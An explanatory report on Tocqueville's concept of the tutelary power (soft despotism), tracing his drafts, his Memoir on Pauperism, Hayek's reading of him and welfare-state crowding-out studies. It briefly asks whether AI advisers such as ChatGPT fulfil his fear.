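# Tocqueville's tutelary power and benevolent AI guidance

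## What did Tocqueville mean by a tutelary power?

A tutelary power is a government that acts as guardian over adults and manages their affairs for their own good. The phrase comes from *Democracy in America* by the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought democratic nations had more to fear from such a guardian than from an old-fashioned tyrant. Later readers usually call this kind of rule soft despotism. American commentators have quoted Tocqueville against the New Deal and the "nanny state", and several writers now apply the idea to AI assistants that advise people on what to believe, choose or do.

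Tocqueville (1805–1859) trained as a magistrate, sat in the French parliament and served as foreign minister for a few months in 1849. In 1831 the government sent him and his friend Gustave de Beaumont to the United States to study prisons, though he later admitted in letters that this was partly a pretext. According to EBSCO's biographical entry, they toured New England and the mid-Atlantic, briefly visited the South and West, and published their book on penitentiaries in 1833. Tocqueville then turned to the book he had really wanted to write, *Democracy in America*. He had hoped that, with enough leisure, he could manage "something passable on the United States". Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville's Democracy in America*, which quotes that remark, reports that Tocqueville's book has been republished more than 150 times and has appeared in fifteen languages.

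The 1835 part of the book deals mostly with American institutions. In the 1840 part, Tocqueville examines how equality of conditions affects people's opinions, feelings and customs, in America or anywhere else. He often used "democracy" to mean this equality, the absence of fixed inherited ranks, more than elections. The passage on the tutelary power is near the end of the 1840 part, in Book Four, chapter 6, "What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear". He opens that chapter by telling readers that five more years of thought have changed the object of his fears since 1835, so the encyclopedia articles that date the idea to that year are mistaken.

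### The passage

Tocqueville imagines a vast crowd of people who are equal and alike. Each chases small pleasures and lives "as a stranger to the fate of all the rest". Their children and close friends are their whole world, a withdrawal that Tocqueville calls individualism. An "immense and tutelary power" stands above them and takes sole charge of their enjoyments and their future.

Tocqueville expects democratic peoples to find "guardians" in their rulers rather than tyrants, in the wording of Henry Reeve, the book's first English translator. The French word is *tuteurs*. In French law, a *tuteur* looks after a minor, or an adult who cannot manage alone, and acts on the ward's interests, including by administering the ward's property. So the image is primarily a legal one, and secondarily a family one.

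Tocqueville calls the power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It is absolute because it insists on being "the sole agent and the only arbiter" of its subjects' happiness, so it alone supplies that happiness and decides what it consists of. It is minute because it manages the details of people's lives, including their security, pleasures, industry and inheritances. The French Civil Code already dictated how parents divided most of an estate. The power is regular because it applies the same rules to everyone, whereas an old despot followed his moods. It is provident because it foresees people's needs and supplies them, so people never have to work out how to meet those needs themselves. Its mildness makes the rest bearable. Tocqueville then asks what remains except to spare people "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

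Tocqueville compares this power to a parent, who also foresees, provides and decides. But a parent prepares the child for adulthood, while this power tries to keep people in "perpetual childhood". In a working note printed in Eduardo Nolla's critical edition of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville describes it as "a sort of paternity without the purpose of bringing the children to manhood."

Tocqueville objects to guardianship that never ends. In another draft, a note on local government quoted in Schleifer's *The Making of Tocqueville's Democracy in America*, he says he can imagine the state acting as guardian to the communes, the smallest French local authorities, if it intends to emancipate them. He writes that the state may treat them like children, but not like fools: "Only fools are kept under supervision throughout their lives."

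The guardian is happy for people to enjoy themselves as long as they think only of enjoyment. In his drafts, Tocqueville writes that only "novice despots" are enemies of joy, and that free governments try to give people happiness rather than pleasure.

Tocqueville then describes the effect on the will, which is "not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided". The government does this through a mesh of small, complicated, uniform rules that even the most original and energetic people cannot break through. It seldom forces people to act, but it hinders them from acting. Reeve translates Tocqueville as saying that such a power "prevents existence", but the critical edition's "prevents birth" is clearer, because the loss consists of undertakings that nobody begins. This loss is also hard to document, since a club that nobody founded has no members to complain. The passage ends by comparing the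 nation to a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

Elections can continue under such a power. In Tocqueville's account, people want both to be led and to remain free, and they try to satisfy both wishes by electing the power that leads them. They console themselves that they "have chosen their own guardians". He considers an elected guardian far preferable to an unaccountable one, and less degrading, because the citizen who obeys can at least imagine that he is obeying himself. In the margin of the manuscript, Tocqueville even wondered whether this was the best one could reasonably hope for from equality, but he didn't publish that doubt. In the published text, he wrote that the identity of the master matters less to him than the obedience. He gave the reason on a loose sheet dated 4 May 1838, where he wrote that whoever runs the administrative machine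 "can change without the machine changing".

The whole portrait is hypothetical. Tocqueville describes where a tendency leads and what despotism "might" look like if it came to democratic nations, not a country he had visited.

### Rome, and three obstacles

To show that this power was new, Tocqueville compares it with that of the Roman emperors. An emperor could use the whole force of the state to take a subject's property or life on a whim. Yet the peoples of the empire kept their own customs, most provinces had separate administrations and many active towns, and what people did at home and at work was mostly outside the emperor's control. His tyranny was terrible for a few people but spared nearly everyone else. In Tocqueville's words, "it was violent, but its range was limited". Despotism in a democratic age would instead be "more extensive and more mild", and would "degrade men without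 tormenting them".

No earlier sovereign, he says, had ever undertaken "personally to tutor and direct every member of the community". The idea had not occurred to anyone, and three obstacles would have defeated a ruler who thought of it:

- Rulers lacked information. They did not know enough about their subjects' lives to manage them.
- Their administration was too crude to carry a detailed rule to every household.
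- Conditions were unequal. Chapter 7 explains why this mattered: a king had to leave part of the work of governing to nobles, who held their position by birth and whom he could not make or unmake at pleasure, so that his power never came down with its full weight on each person.

Tocqueville's list of what held earlier rulers back includes neither law nor conscience. On this account, they left daily life alone because they lacked the means to control it, and he believed that education, better administration and equality were removing these obstacles as he wrote. One case he had in mind was a commission on the railway from Lyon to Marseille, which the politician Adolphe Thiers told him about on 27 May 1837. Thiers had persuaded every member that the French state must always carry out great public works at its own expense and with its own agents. Tocqueville recorded the conversation, with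 a reminder to use it when he wrote about centralisation.

Tocqueville thinks equality also explains why this power is mild. Where fortunes are small and people are alike, manners soften, passions weaken, and the ruler becomes more moderate too. He allows that democratic governments may turn violent or cruel in moments of great danger, but he expects such crises to be "rare and brief", a prediction that the history of the twentieth century counts against.

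### A thing without a name

Tocqueville writes that the words "despotism" and "tyranny" do not fit because the thing is new, and since he cannot name it, he must try to define it. In his drafts he copied out the definition of despotism from the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century French reference work: the tyrannical, arbitrary and absolute government of one man, who has no law but his caprices. He added that one *power* could govern this way as well as one man, since the entry was written before the revolutionary assembly had shown that an assembly could be despotic. Even with this change the definition fits badly, because the tutelary power has no caprices. In another note he calls the word "despotism" "unfortunate".

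"Tyranny" is the wrong word for a different reason. Tocqueville had separated tyranny from arbitrary power in the 1835 part of *Democracy in America*. He held that a tyrant who rules through the law is not ruling arbitrarily, and that an official who acts arbitrarily for the good of the community is not a tyrant. By those definitions, a guardian who works for people's happiness by fixed rules is neither tyrannical nor arbitrary. Tocqueville still used "despotism" in the chapter's title and in the phrase "administrative despotism".

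Tocqueville's readers gave the tutelary power the name "soft despotism". Popik's history of the expression, *Soft Despotism*, finds that it never appears in *Democracy in America* and traces its link with Tocqueville back to at least 1963, to a chapter in Leo Strauss and Joseph Cropsey's *History of Political Philosophy* that puts only the word "soft" in quotation marks. Marvin Zetterbaum used the label in 1967, and Paul Rahe put it in the title of a book in 2009. The adjective is close to Tocqueville's French word, *doux*, which can mean soft as well as mild.

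The label has since taken on a broader meaning. Dimitrios Halikias, a scholar at Princeton, uses it for the discipline of public opinion and the market as well as that of the state. The label also invites the objection, which Zetterbaum raised in a footnote to his own use of it, that Tocqueville was "guilty of grossly underestimating man's capacity for violence". That is a fair criticism of Tocqueville's forecast, but it does less to weaken his description of mild despotism, which doesn't depend on harsher kinds having died out.

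### How the picture changed in the drafts

In 1835 Tocqueville had written that Europe faced either democratic liberty or the tyranny of the Caesars. In the winter of 1836–37 his friend Louis de Kergorlay wrote to him from Germany that he trembled to see Europe ruled by armies in the name of equality, with the sort of order one finds "in a regiment, in a classroom, in a prison", and grown men turned into small boys to be spanked. Schleifer thinks this letter almost certainly lies behind the drafts in which Tocqueville imagines a nation run like a barracks by soldiers and clerks, though the published version keeps only the clerks.

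In a note dated 7 March 1838, Tocqueville settled on the new image of a society "asleep rather than chained in the arms of clerks and soldiers", part college, part seminary and part regiment. He now dismissed the image of the Caesars he had used in 1835 as "declamatory, common, hackneyed and false".

A month later he sounds less certain. In a note of 6 April he calls the Caesars a bogeyman that can frighten nobody, "although at bottom that is not so unreasonable as we think". He tells himself to stay close to what readers can see around them, and to prefer the truth that is "the most easily grasped and the most useful" to the most complete one. He therefore chose to write about the tutelary power partly because it would persuade readers, and he had not ruled out the older danger. An outline of this part of the book dated 28 July 1838 still ended with a scene from the fall of Rome. In December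 1851, within twelve years of the book's publication, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power and became the kind of Caesar Tocqueville had cut from it. Tocqueville then gave up politics, and wrote to a friend that the new regime meant to govern with the peasants and the soldiers.

The drafts also qualify his claim that people would find no model for the new oppression in their memories. Every Frenchman of his class could remember school, and many could remember serving in a regiment, but Tocqueville had not seen a whole nation run like one. Nolla's notes cite an article by Roger Boesche that finds similarities between this oppression and the prison, which Tocqueville had crossed the Atlantic to inspect.

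### The tyranny of the majority

The tutelary power is different from the tyranny of the majority, the better-known danger Tocqueville described in 1835, though readers sometimes confuse the two. His idea of majority tyranny goes back to September 1831, when the Boston historian Jared Sparks remarked to him that the majority had sometimes wished to oppress the minority. In the finished chapter, Tocqueville asks where a wronged American can go for redress, since public opinion is the majority, the legislature represents it, the executive depends on it, and the jury is the majority sitting in court.

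The more original half of the chapter is about opinion. Tocqueville argues that a king can control what people do, while a majority also influences what they want and stops them from arguing as well as resisting. Under this tyranny, he writes, "the body is left free, and the soul is enslaved". An American author may write anything within certain limits. If he goes beyond them, nobody burns him at the stake, but his career is over, those who agree with him keep quiet, and he eventually falls silent too, as if sorry for having told the truth.

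Both fears concern a power that can control people without executing them. The majority acts through neighbours and readers, and the dissenter it punishes loses his friends and knows why. The guardian is an administration that punishes hardly anyone and gives everyone the same care. According to Schleifer, Tocqueville saw the majority as the nearer danger in America, where it acted through the state legislatures, and the bureaucratic state as the danger in Europe, above all in France. Tocqueville came to fear the guardian later, but he did not stop fearing the majority, which Schleifer finds still at work in the 1840 volumes in a subtler form. Schleifer counts four democratic despotisms in Tocqueville's thinking between 1831 and 1840, the other two being an all-powerful legislature and a single ruler.

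*Greatness and the Machine*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and trains their builders, draws the contrast more neatly. It argues that in Tocqueville's day public opinion governed what people thought and the state governed what they did, whereas AI could govern both at once. This division is a little too neat, because Tocqueville expected people under a tutelary power to stop thinking for themselves too, though from lack of practice rather than from fear, as the American author does.

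### AI advisers in late 2026

An AI adviser is an AI assistant that people consult about what to believe, choose or do, and that may also act for them. The most widely documented is OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. OpenAI's usage data come from automated sorting of a million messages a month from adult consumers. Practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1% of requests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. This category includes tutoring, how-to questions, health and fitness, so it overstates how often people hand over a decision. The figures for work come closer to measuring this. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work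 most to make decisions*, reports that decision-making accounts for 21.6% of American work requests and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

More than 250 people entered an essay contest that included the question of whether AI fulfils or transforms Tocqueville's fear, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Tocqueville and Technology the winners*. Tocqueville thought no ruler had ever tried to tutor and direct each member of a community in person. Two of the three obstacles he named were a lack of information and a lack of administrative means. An AI system that learns about its user from the conversation and answers a billion people separately has overcome both. Company-owned AI systems now tutor people daily at their own request, but it is much less obvious whether they also direct anyone.

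## How did he think it would weaken people?

Tocqueville thought people would lose their abilities through disuse, because they would no longer need them, without the guardian having to take them away. He traced this loss to equality, which he believed pushes people both toward independence, and perhaps anarchy, and toward servitude. Nations see the first danger coming and prepare to resist it, but they follow the "longer, more secret, but more certain road" to servitude without noticing.

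### From equality to dependence

In an aristocracy, families kept the same rank for centuries, often in the same place. Every man had someone above him whose protection he needed and someone below him whose help he could claim. Tocqueville compares this to a chain running from the peasant to the king, and writes that democracy breaks it. More and more people then have enough money and education to look after themselves, though not enough to have much influence over anyone else. They owe nothing to anybody, expect nothing from anybody, and imagine that "their whole destiny is in their own hands".

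Tocqueville distinguishes individualism from selfishness, which he considers a blind instinct as old as the world. Individualism is calm and considered, and it comes more from bad judgement than from a bad heart. A devoted father and loyal friend can still have it. At first it damages only his public virtues, but Tocqueville expects it to damage his other virtues in time and finally become selfishness.

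Such people show their bad judgement when they need help. People in a democracy are, as Tocqueville puts it, "at once independent and powerless". Nobody is obliged to help them, and their equals are as weak as they are. Only the state is stronger, so they turn to it and eventually see it as their one necessary support. He thinks this explains why people who cannot bear a superior will patiently submit to a master.

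Tocqueville also thought that private life in a democracy is so busy that people have little energy left for public business. They fear disorder because it threatens their comfort, so they give the government more power to keep the peace. They hate obeying a neighbour who is no better than they are, but nobody envies the state because it is so far above everyone. Eventually they find voting and public meetings a nuisance, and no one has to take their rights by force because, he writes, "they themselves willingly loosen their hold".

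In a footnote, Tocqueville describes another mechanism, which doesn't depend on envy or fear. Many people in a democracy are working alone on something difficult or new. Each agrees that the government should generally stay out of private business, but asks it to help with his own project as an exception. Enough exceptions bring the government into everything, even though each person wanted to limit it. The government also outlasts all of these people, so Tocqueville concludes that a democracy becomes more centralised as it ages.

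Tocqueville thinks that when the government does much of what people used to do, their free action becomes "less useful and less frequent". Choosing for yourself is less useful once someone else has dealt with the matter, so people choose less often, and with less practice they get worse at it. He expects them to gradually lose "the faculties of thinking, feeling, and acting for themselves". He offers no theory of how a faculty fades, but seems to treat judgement as a habit that people can lose.

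Tocqueville had already described the end result in 1835. In some countries of Europe, he wrote, a man takes no interest in the policing of his street or the repair of his church, because he thinks they belong to "a powerful stranger whom he calls the Government". Even if his own children are in danger, he folds his arms and waits for the nation to rescue them. He cowers before the most minor official but defies the law as soon as the official is gone.

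Supporters of centralisation replied that the government ran local affairs better than the residents could. Tocqueville grants that this may be true where the government is alert and informed and the residents are slow and ignorant, but he adds that centralisation widens this gap. When a government takes over because people are incapable, they lose practice and become less capable. Any later comparison then favours the government, which strengthens the case for taking over. In the 1840 part, Tocqueville says that a central government can also collect what little knowledge a country has and borrow more from abroad, as the pasha of Egypt had done from Europe, until it alone is competent to run things.

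Tocqueville's evidence comes mostly from comparing America with France, which differed in many ways besides their administration. He admits that the Americans' land, religion and earlier habits also shaped them, and stresses that the English settlers arrived with experience of juries, free speech and public affairs. So Americans may have kept their local government because they were already capable citizens, as well as becoming capable by taking part in it. Tocqueville believed both, but we can't tell from his comparison how much each contributed.

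### Why small matters do more harm

Tocqueville was inclined to think that if people could keep one kind of freedom without the other, they would need freedom less "in great things than in little ones".

Tocqueville thought control over small things would weaken people because it happens every day and affects everyone. A command on a grave and rare occasion reminds people that they have a ruler, but it affects only a few of them and then ends. People don't resist control over small things because no single instance is worth a fight, but it "crosses them at every turn" until they give up using their will at all.

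People also learn to govern themselves by handling small matters. Tocqueville wrote that a man takes little interest in the fate of the whole state because he cannot see how it affects him, but if someone proposes to run a road across the end of his estate, he sees at once how a small public matter affects his private interests. Local business also keeps bringing the same neighbours together, so they have to get to know each other and adapt. National politics occupies a few leading politicians, who meet from time to time and often lose touch afterwards.

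One could reply that people who hand over small decisions have more attention for large ones. Tocqueville accepts a similar argument about beliefs, since nobody can check all of them personally, but he does not extend it to running one's own affairs. He assumes, plausibly but without argument, that people use the same will to decide about a road as to decide about a constitution.

### Why elections would not save them

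In Tocqueville's argument, people take comfort in having elected their guardians, and this removes the warning they would get from a ruler they had not chosen. A man accepts leading-strings, the reins parents used for toddlers, because he sees that the people as a whole are holding the other end. Tocqueville adds that when a government shares the people's interests and inclinations, they feel that whatever they give it they are giving to themselves. They may hate the individuals in office, but "they always love that power itself", so their anger changes who governs without ending the guardianship.

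Tocqueville then argues that people would also choose their leaders badly. He observes that countries that had introduced elections while centralising their administration treated the people as unfit to manage minor affairs, where common sense is enough, yet trusted them to choose the national government. He finds it hard to see how people who have entirely given up governing themselves could choose their leaders well. When the results disappoint, these countries try one voting system after another, though he thinks the trouble comes much more from how the country is run than from its electoral rules.

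This is a weaker argument than the one about small matters. A diner can judge a meal without being able to cook, and a voter may be able to judge a government without having run a parish. Tocqueville's best answer would probably be that voters also have to judge promises, which is hard if they have never handled the kind of business the promises are about.

Tocqueville didn't expect an elected guardian to last. He called a constitution that is republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else "a short-lived monster". He expected the nation to grow tired of its representatives and of itself, and then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his picture of a people kept permanently in childhood.

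### The circle of associations

Tocqueville used "association" to mean any group that citizens form to do something together, from a club to a political league. When he first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly promised not to drink spirits, he thought it was a joke, because he couldn't see why they didn't just drink water at home. He later understood that they were setting a widely visible example, as a great lord does when he dresses plainly to discourage luxury. He guessed that in France each of the 100,000 would have written separately to the government to ask it to watch the public houses.

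Tocqueville argues in Book Two, chapter 5 that citizens would grow even weaker if the government did more to make up for their weakness, which many of his countrymen thought it should do. When the government does a job that an association could have done, people have one less reason to combine. Eventually they lose "the notion of combining together", so when the next need comes up, it doesn't occur to them to look for allies. They ask the government, which takes on another job. He calls these "causes and effects which unceasingly engender each other".

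In Tocqueville's account, people first lose the idea of forming an association. People who have forgotten how to run a committee can relearn it, but only if they think of forming one. In chapter 7 he describes the reverse process, in which people who may meet freely for any purpose are reminded by every new want that they could form an association.

He also thought a government could replace some of the largest American companies, but not the countless small undertakings that citizens carry out every day. It would do harm if it tried to lead opinion, he argued, because people develop their minds and feelings only by influencing each other. He writes that a government can only lay down strict rules, and that it is never easy to tell "its advice and its commands" apart.

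The circle is an empirical claim that could be wrong. Public money might help associations start, or the government might take on only what nobody else was going to do. Tocqueville doesn't consider either possibility in the chapter.

### What held the process back

Tocqueville thought a democratic people needed an active and powerful government, and he only wanted to stop it from abusing its strength. In an appendix, he writes that people should above all resist "general apathy", more than despotism itself, since apathy can lead to either despotism or anarchy just as easily. Where nobody cares, a government with a few troops can oppress people one day, and a party of some thirty men can do it the next.

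Tocqueville's first remedy is local self-government, modelled on the New England township of two or three thousand people. If the town needed a school, its elected officers, called selectmen, called all the voters together and explained the need, the likely cost and the best site. The voters then decided whether to build, chose the site and approved the money. Any ten citizens could demand a meeting about a project of their own. A township had nineteen principal offices, including constable, road surveyor and overseer of the poor, and an inhabitant who refused to serve had to pay a fine. Tocqueville compares town meetings to primary schools because they bring liberty within people's reach and teach them to use it. Goldhammer and Welch (2021), in a Harvard working paper, summarise his antidote to individualism as an active citizenry spread around the country.

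Local government also obstructs the central government. Central authorities in America had to rely on town and county officers, whom they often couldn't control, to carry out their decisions. Tocqueville calls these local bodies "concealed break-waters" because an oppressive law would lose force before it reached anyone.

Tocqueville knew this system had drawbacks. Americans often abandoned useful projects that needed constant attention, and he thought it indisputable that the people often manage public business very badly. But he valued democracy less for what it does than for "what it causes to be done". A person who helps to govern gains new ideas and some self-respect, and learns something even from candidates who try to deceive him.

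Juries train people in a similar way. Tocqueville calls the jury a free public school that is always open. He says he does not know whether it helps the people in the lawsuit, but he is certain that it helps those who decide it. He cares most about juries in civil cases. Few people expect to face a criminal charge, but anyone may be sued, so each juror learns to judge his neighbour as he would want to be judged. Jurors also have to attend to affairs that are not their own, which makes them less selfish.

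In a civil case, the judge sums up the arguments for these jurors, points out the exact question of fact and answers the question of law. Tocqueville describes the judge's influence on the verdict as "almost unlimited", yet he considered the jury one of the best schools of judgement. He evidently did not think that expert guidance must weaken people, at least where they still have to listen to both sides, give the verdict themselves and answer for it.

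Associations give ordinary people some of the strength that nobles once had, because a government cannot quietly crush a large organisation as it can a lone citizen. They also teach people how to cooperate. Tocqueville calls political associations "large free schools". He thinks cooperation starts more easily in politics than in business, because people who have never worked together are afraid to risk their money in a joint company, but joining a political association costs them nothing. There they learn how a large group keeps order and how to give up some of their own will for a common aim, and they can later use both skills in business.

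Newspapers let associations form. In a large country, people who want the same thing usually don't know about each other, and a newspaper puts the same thought into thousands of minds at once. Tocqueville believed that the number of newspapers depended less on their price than on how much people had to do together, so a country with many local powers would have many papers. The press also protects individuals, because an oppressed man with no powerful friends can use it to appeal to the whole nation and, if the nation won't listen, to mankind.

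Courts are especially well suited to countering this kind of danger. Tocqueville feared a government that controls people through small details, and judges spend their time on the details of private disputes. A court helps only when asked, but it has to hear even the weakest person who brings a complaint.

Forms are procedures, such as jury deliberation or debate, that delay action and give people time to judge. People in democracies find them irritating because they want results at once, and Tocqueville expected people to respect forms least when they most needed them. He valued forms for the delay, which slows down the strong and gives the weak "time to look about".

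Tocqueville was less sure that a country without these institutions could acquire them. In 1835 he wrote that municipal freedom is rarely created and grows almost by itself, over a long time, but in 1840 he wrote that local liberties in a democratic age would always be the product of "artificial contrivance". If his earlier view was right, his remedies work best in countries that already have them.

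### Five predictions

The five predictions below are this report's reading of Tocqueville's argument, as he never drew up such a list himself. They are worded so that they apply to any guardian and so that evidence could count against them.

1. Delegation spreads from small matters to large ones. People who let a guardian handle the details of daily life will later let it handle important things as well. Tocqueville also describes movement the other way, since he thinks a government that controls great affairs can hardly keep out of the details.
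2. Unused judgement declines. People who have relied on guidance will do worse without it than they used to, or than similar people who never relied on it.
3. Joint action falls. People will start fewer associations and take their problems to the guardian one by one.
4. People stay content and feel free. They will be satisfied with the arrangement, and will point out that they chose it.
5. Political choice gets worse. Voters who no longer manage anything themselves will become worse at choosing who governs them.

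The decline of judgement matters most, because if people keep their abilities, handing over decisions may just save them time. Their contentment supports Tocqueville's argument only if their judgement has also declined, since people would be content too with guidance that only did them good.

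## Did the welfare state bear him out?

Tocqueville's guardian was a government, and in the twentieth century many governments took on part of the work he described. They pay pensions and insure people against illness and unemployment, under rules that treat everyone alike. Social scientists have since measured whether people under such governments trust each other less and do less together, which provides evidence on some of his predictions that doesn't depend on AI.

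### The Memoir on Pauperism

Tocqueville had already studied an early form of state provision, the English Poor Law. His *Mémoire sur le paupérisme* (*Memoir on Pauperism*), which he presented to a learned society in Cherbourg in 1835, starts from the puzzle that the richest countries had the most people living on relief. Public charity supported a sixth of the population in England, while estimates for Portugal, where people ate and dressed far worse, ranged from one in 25 inhabitants to one in 98. He found the same pattern inside France, where nearly a sixth of people in the rich Nord needed charity, against one in 58 in the poor and rural Creuse.

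Tocqueville blamed pauperism first on industry and then on the law. A farmer can eat his crop in a bad year, but a factory worker depends on customers who can stop buying. People in rich countries also come to need more, and they relieve hardships that a poorer society would not notice.

Tocqueville thought the Poor Law made matters worse because it gave the poor a legal right to relief. He believed that people work either to survive or to improve their lives, that only the first motive is strong enough to move most of them, and that guaranteed relief weakens it. He considered two safeguards, helping only the blameless and demanding work in return, and thought both would fail. The parish official could see that a man was hungry but could rarely tell whose fault it was. He would pay him anyway, because turning him away did immediate harm, while the harm to society from paying was distant.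 Demanding work would fail because there was often no useful work to give.

Tocqueville also thought that this right humiliated the people who used it. Most rights honour a person, but claiming this one publicly recorded his failure. Private alms at least created a bond between giver and receiver. When the money came from a tax, the rich man saw the poor man as a greedy stranger, and the poor man felt no gratitude for money that nobody could refuse him.

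Tocqueville's evidence included a court hearing he attended in England in 1833. A pregnant woman whose husband had gone to sea and sent her nothing asked for relief. Her father-in-law, a prosperous merchant in the same town, refused to support her even when the magistrates pressed him, so they ordered the parish to pay. Tocqueville's host, himself a magistrate, was sure the merchant would have helped if there had been no Poor Law. If he was right, public help displaced private help in this family, but he was guessing. The merchant had resisted the magistrates' pressure in open court, and he might have refused even without a Poor Law.

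Tocqueville accepted public help for infants, the old, the sick and the insane, for everyone during a temporary disaster, and for free schools for poor children. According to *Memoirs on Pauperism and Other Writings*, he conceded that some government assistance to the poor seemed necessary in the modern world. But he objected to a regular, permanent, administrative system for meeting their needs. He predicted that it would dry up savings, hold back trade, and end in violent revolution once the people receiving relief were almost as numerous as those paying for it.

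The *Memoir* argues that relief damages the motives and self-respect of the poor, who feel the shame of it. In the argument Tocqueville published in 1840, the tutelary power looks after everyone, and people lose their abilities through lack of practice without feeling that anything is wrong. A pension paid to every old person doesn't require listing anyone as a failure or having an official judge who deserves it. It therefore escapes much of the criticism in the *Memoir*, but it resembles the tutelary power more closely than parish relief did.

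### Hayek sets a time limit

In 1956 the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote a foreword to the American paperback of *The Road to Serfdom*, his wartime warning that economic planning destroys liberty. He recommended Tocqueville's 1840 chapter to readers who wanted to see how well Tocqueville had foreseen "the psychological effects of the modern welfare state". The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, quoted this advice that June and reprinted most of the chapter as *The Despotism of Democratic Nations*.

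Hayek had to explain why six years of Labour government in Britain after the war had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. In the foreword to *The Road to Serfdom*, which *Hayek's prefaces to Road to Serfdom* (2013) reproduces at length, he answered that his critics had missed one of the book's main points. He said the most important effect of extensive government control was "an alteration in the character of the people", which would take perhaps one or two generations.

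This answer protected him from early refutation, but it also gave later readers a rough idea of when to check his claim. Seventy years have passed since he wrote it, more than two generations by most reckonings. Hayek also objected to less of the welfare state than his reputation suggests. He called some of its aims "practicable and laudable" and worried about the means, especially when officials used coercion or treated cases differently to reach a goal that a change in the general rules would have reached more slowly.

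### The crowding-out studies

Social scientists call the modern version of this worry the crowding-out hypothesis. It holds that families, neighbours and voluntary groups have less to do when the state takes over obligations people used to owe each other, and that as a result their ties weaken, people feel less duty to others, and trust declines. Researchers call these ties, norms and trust "social capital". Supporters of the opposite hypothesis, crowding in, argue that a welfare state gives people the money and free time to join organisations, and funds many of those organisations.

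The Nordic countries are the hard case for Tocqueville because their welfare states provide the most. *The social capital of European welfare states* (Van Oorschot and Arts, 2005) compared 23 European countries using a survey of 28,894 people from 1999 and 2000. It measured social capital on eight scales: active membership of organisations, passive membership, ties to friends, ties to family, political engagement, trust in other people, trust in institutions, and what it called trustworthiness. The table gives average public social spending in the 1990s and three of the eight measures for each of the paper's five groups of countries.

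| Countries | Social spending (% of GDP) | Active memberships per person | Trust in other people (scale 1–2) | Trust in institutions (scale 6–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 31.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 16.3 |
| Continental | 26.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 15.4 |
| British and Irish | 21.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 15.4 |
| Southern | 20.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Central and eastern | 19.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13.7 |

The top row has the highest numbers, but it should have the lowest if provision crowded out joint action. The spending figures for central and eastern Europe come from a different source and aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The Nordic countries were also richer than the average of the fifteen countries then in the European Union, which is not what a reader of the *Memoir* would expect.

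Across the 23 countries, welfare spending correlated with active membership (0.56) and with trust in other people (0.63). When van Oorschot and Arts allowed for national wealth, these correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. Rich countries tend to have both larger welfare states and more associations, so the country averages are better evidence against a strong crowding-out effect than for the idea that welfare spending makes people join associations.

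Van Oorschot and Arts then looked at individuals, adjusting for age, income, education, religion and several features of their country. People in higher-spending countries still belonged to more organisations and had slightly stronger ties to friends. The clearest exception was trustworthiness, measured by attitudes to benefit fraud, tax evasion, lying for personal gain and taking bribes. People in higher-spending countries were a little readier to excuse these.

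This finding comes closest to what Hayek predicted about character, although the survey asked what people would excuse, not what they did. It also depends on the adjustments, since the Nordic countries had the highest average score for trustworthiness before adjustment. All the country characteristics together explained less than 4% of the differences between people on this measure and less than 3% on active membership, so whether someone joins a group depends mostly on other things.

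Evidence about family life is harder to interpret. Van Oorschot and Arts cite a 2002 study of people aged 60 or over in 13 countries, in which older Scandinavians had the least contact with family and friends. Their own data on adults of all ages did not show the same pattern. Danes and Finns scored low on ties to family, while Swedes scored near the top. Either way, this kind of evidence fits Tocqueville's account poorly. Social scientists count weaker family ties as crowding out, but a country where people see less of their relatives and belong to more associations has moved away from the withdrawal into private life that he called individualism.

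The studies disagree most about volunteering. Van Oorschot and Arts cite earlier work by Salamon and Sokolowski that found a correlation of 0.63 between social spending and the rate of volunteering in 23 countries. *Volunteering and the State* (2009), a discussion paper covering members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found instead that higher public social spending made an individual less likely to volunteer.

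Part of the disagreement may come from lumping different kinds of volunteering together. Norton's (2011) blog post *Crowding out and in* describes an analysis by Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen that looked separately at voluntary work in welfare, health and community action against problems such as poverty and poor housing. People did less of this work where the state spent more on welfare. That makes sense, because adequate benefits reduce the need for soup kitchens but not for choirs. It also fits the start of Tocqueville's circle of associations. But if people were forgetting how to form associations at all, choirs would close too, and Nordic membership figures show no sign of that.

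*The welfare state and social capital in Europe* distinguishes the size of a welfare state, roughly how much it spends, from its generosity, roughly how well its benefits protect the people who need them. Most studies mix the two. Larger welfare states went with somewhat less social capital, as Tocqueville would have expected, but more generous ones went with more, and the link with generosity was much stronger. A country can spend a lot because many people are out of work, so total spending is a poor guide to generosity.

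### The decline of American associations

Tocqueville's modern readers find their best material in America, because it was his model of a country full of associations. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that Americans had stopped joining them. According to van Oorschot and Arts, he used figures on volunteering, voting, trust and membership, and found that social capital declined between 1930 and 1998. Putnam blamed this mostly on the passing of an unusually civic-minded generation and on television, and less on pressures of time and money and on suburban sprawl. He doubted that the welfare state was a major cause.

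Other researchers disputed the decline itself. Everett Ladd argued that Putnam had used surveys uncritically and that some of the declines were statistical artefacts. Pamela Paxton measured association by group memberships and evenings spent with friends or neighbours, and found no fall between 1975 and 1994, though trust did fall. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found only small declines in volunteering and membership between 1952 and 1998, but large ones in visits to friends and relatives.

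*Does Government Crowd Out Social Capital?*, from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, follows religiosity, trust and marriage through the twentieth century and suggests that the growth of government could be crowding out the institutions that maintain social bonds. The timing fits, but Americans also bought televisions and moved to the suburbs in those decades. Government grew further in Sweden, where, according to van Oorschot and Arts, Bo Rothstein found that trust, political engagement and activity in voluntary organisations had risen while the welfare state was developing. In Britain, participation held up but trust fell. If welfare provision were the main cause of the American decline, countries that provided more should have seen larger declines.

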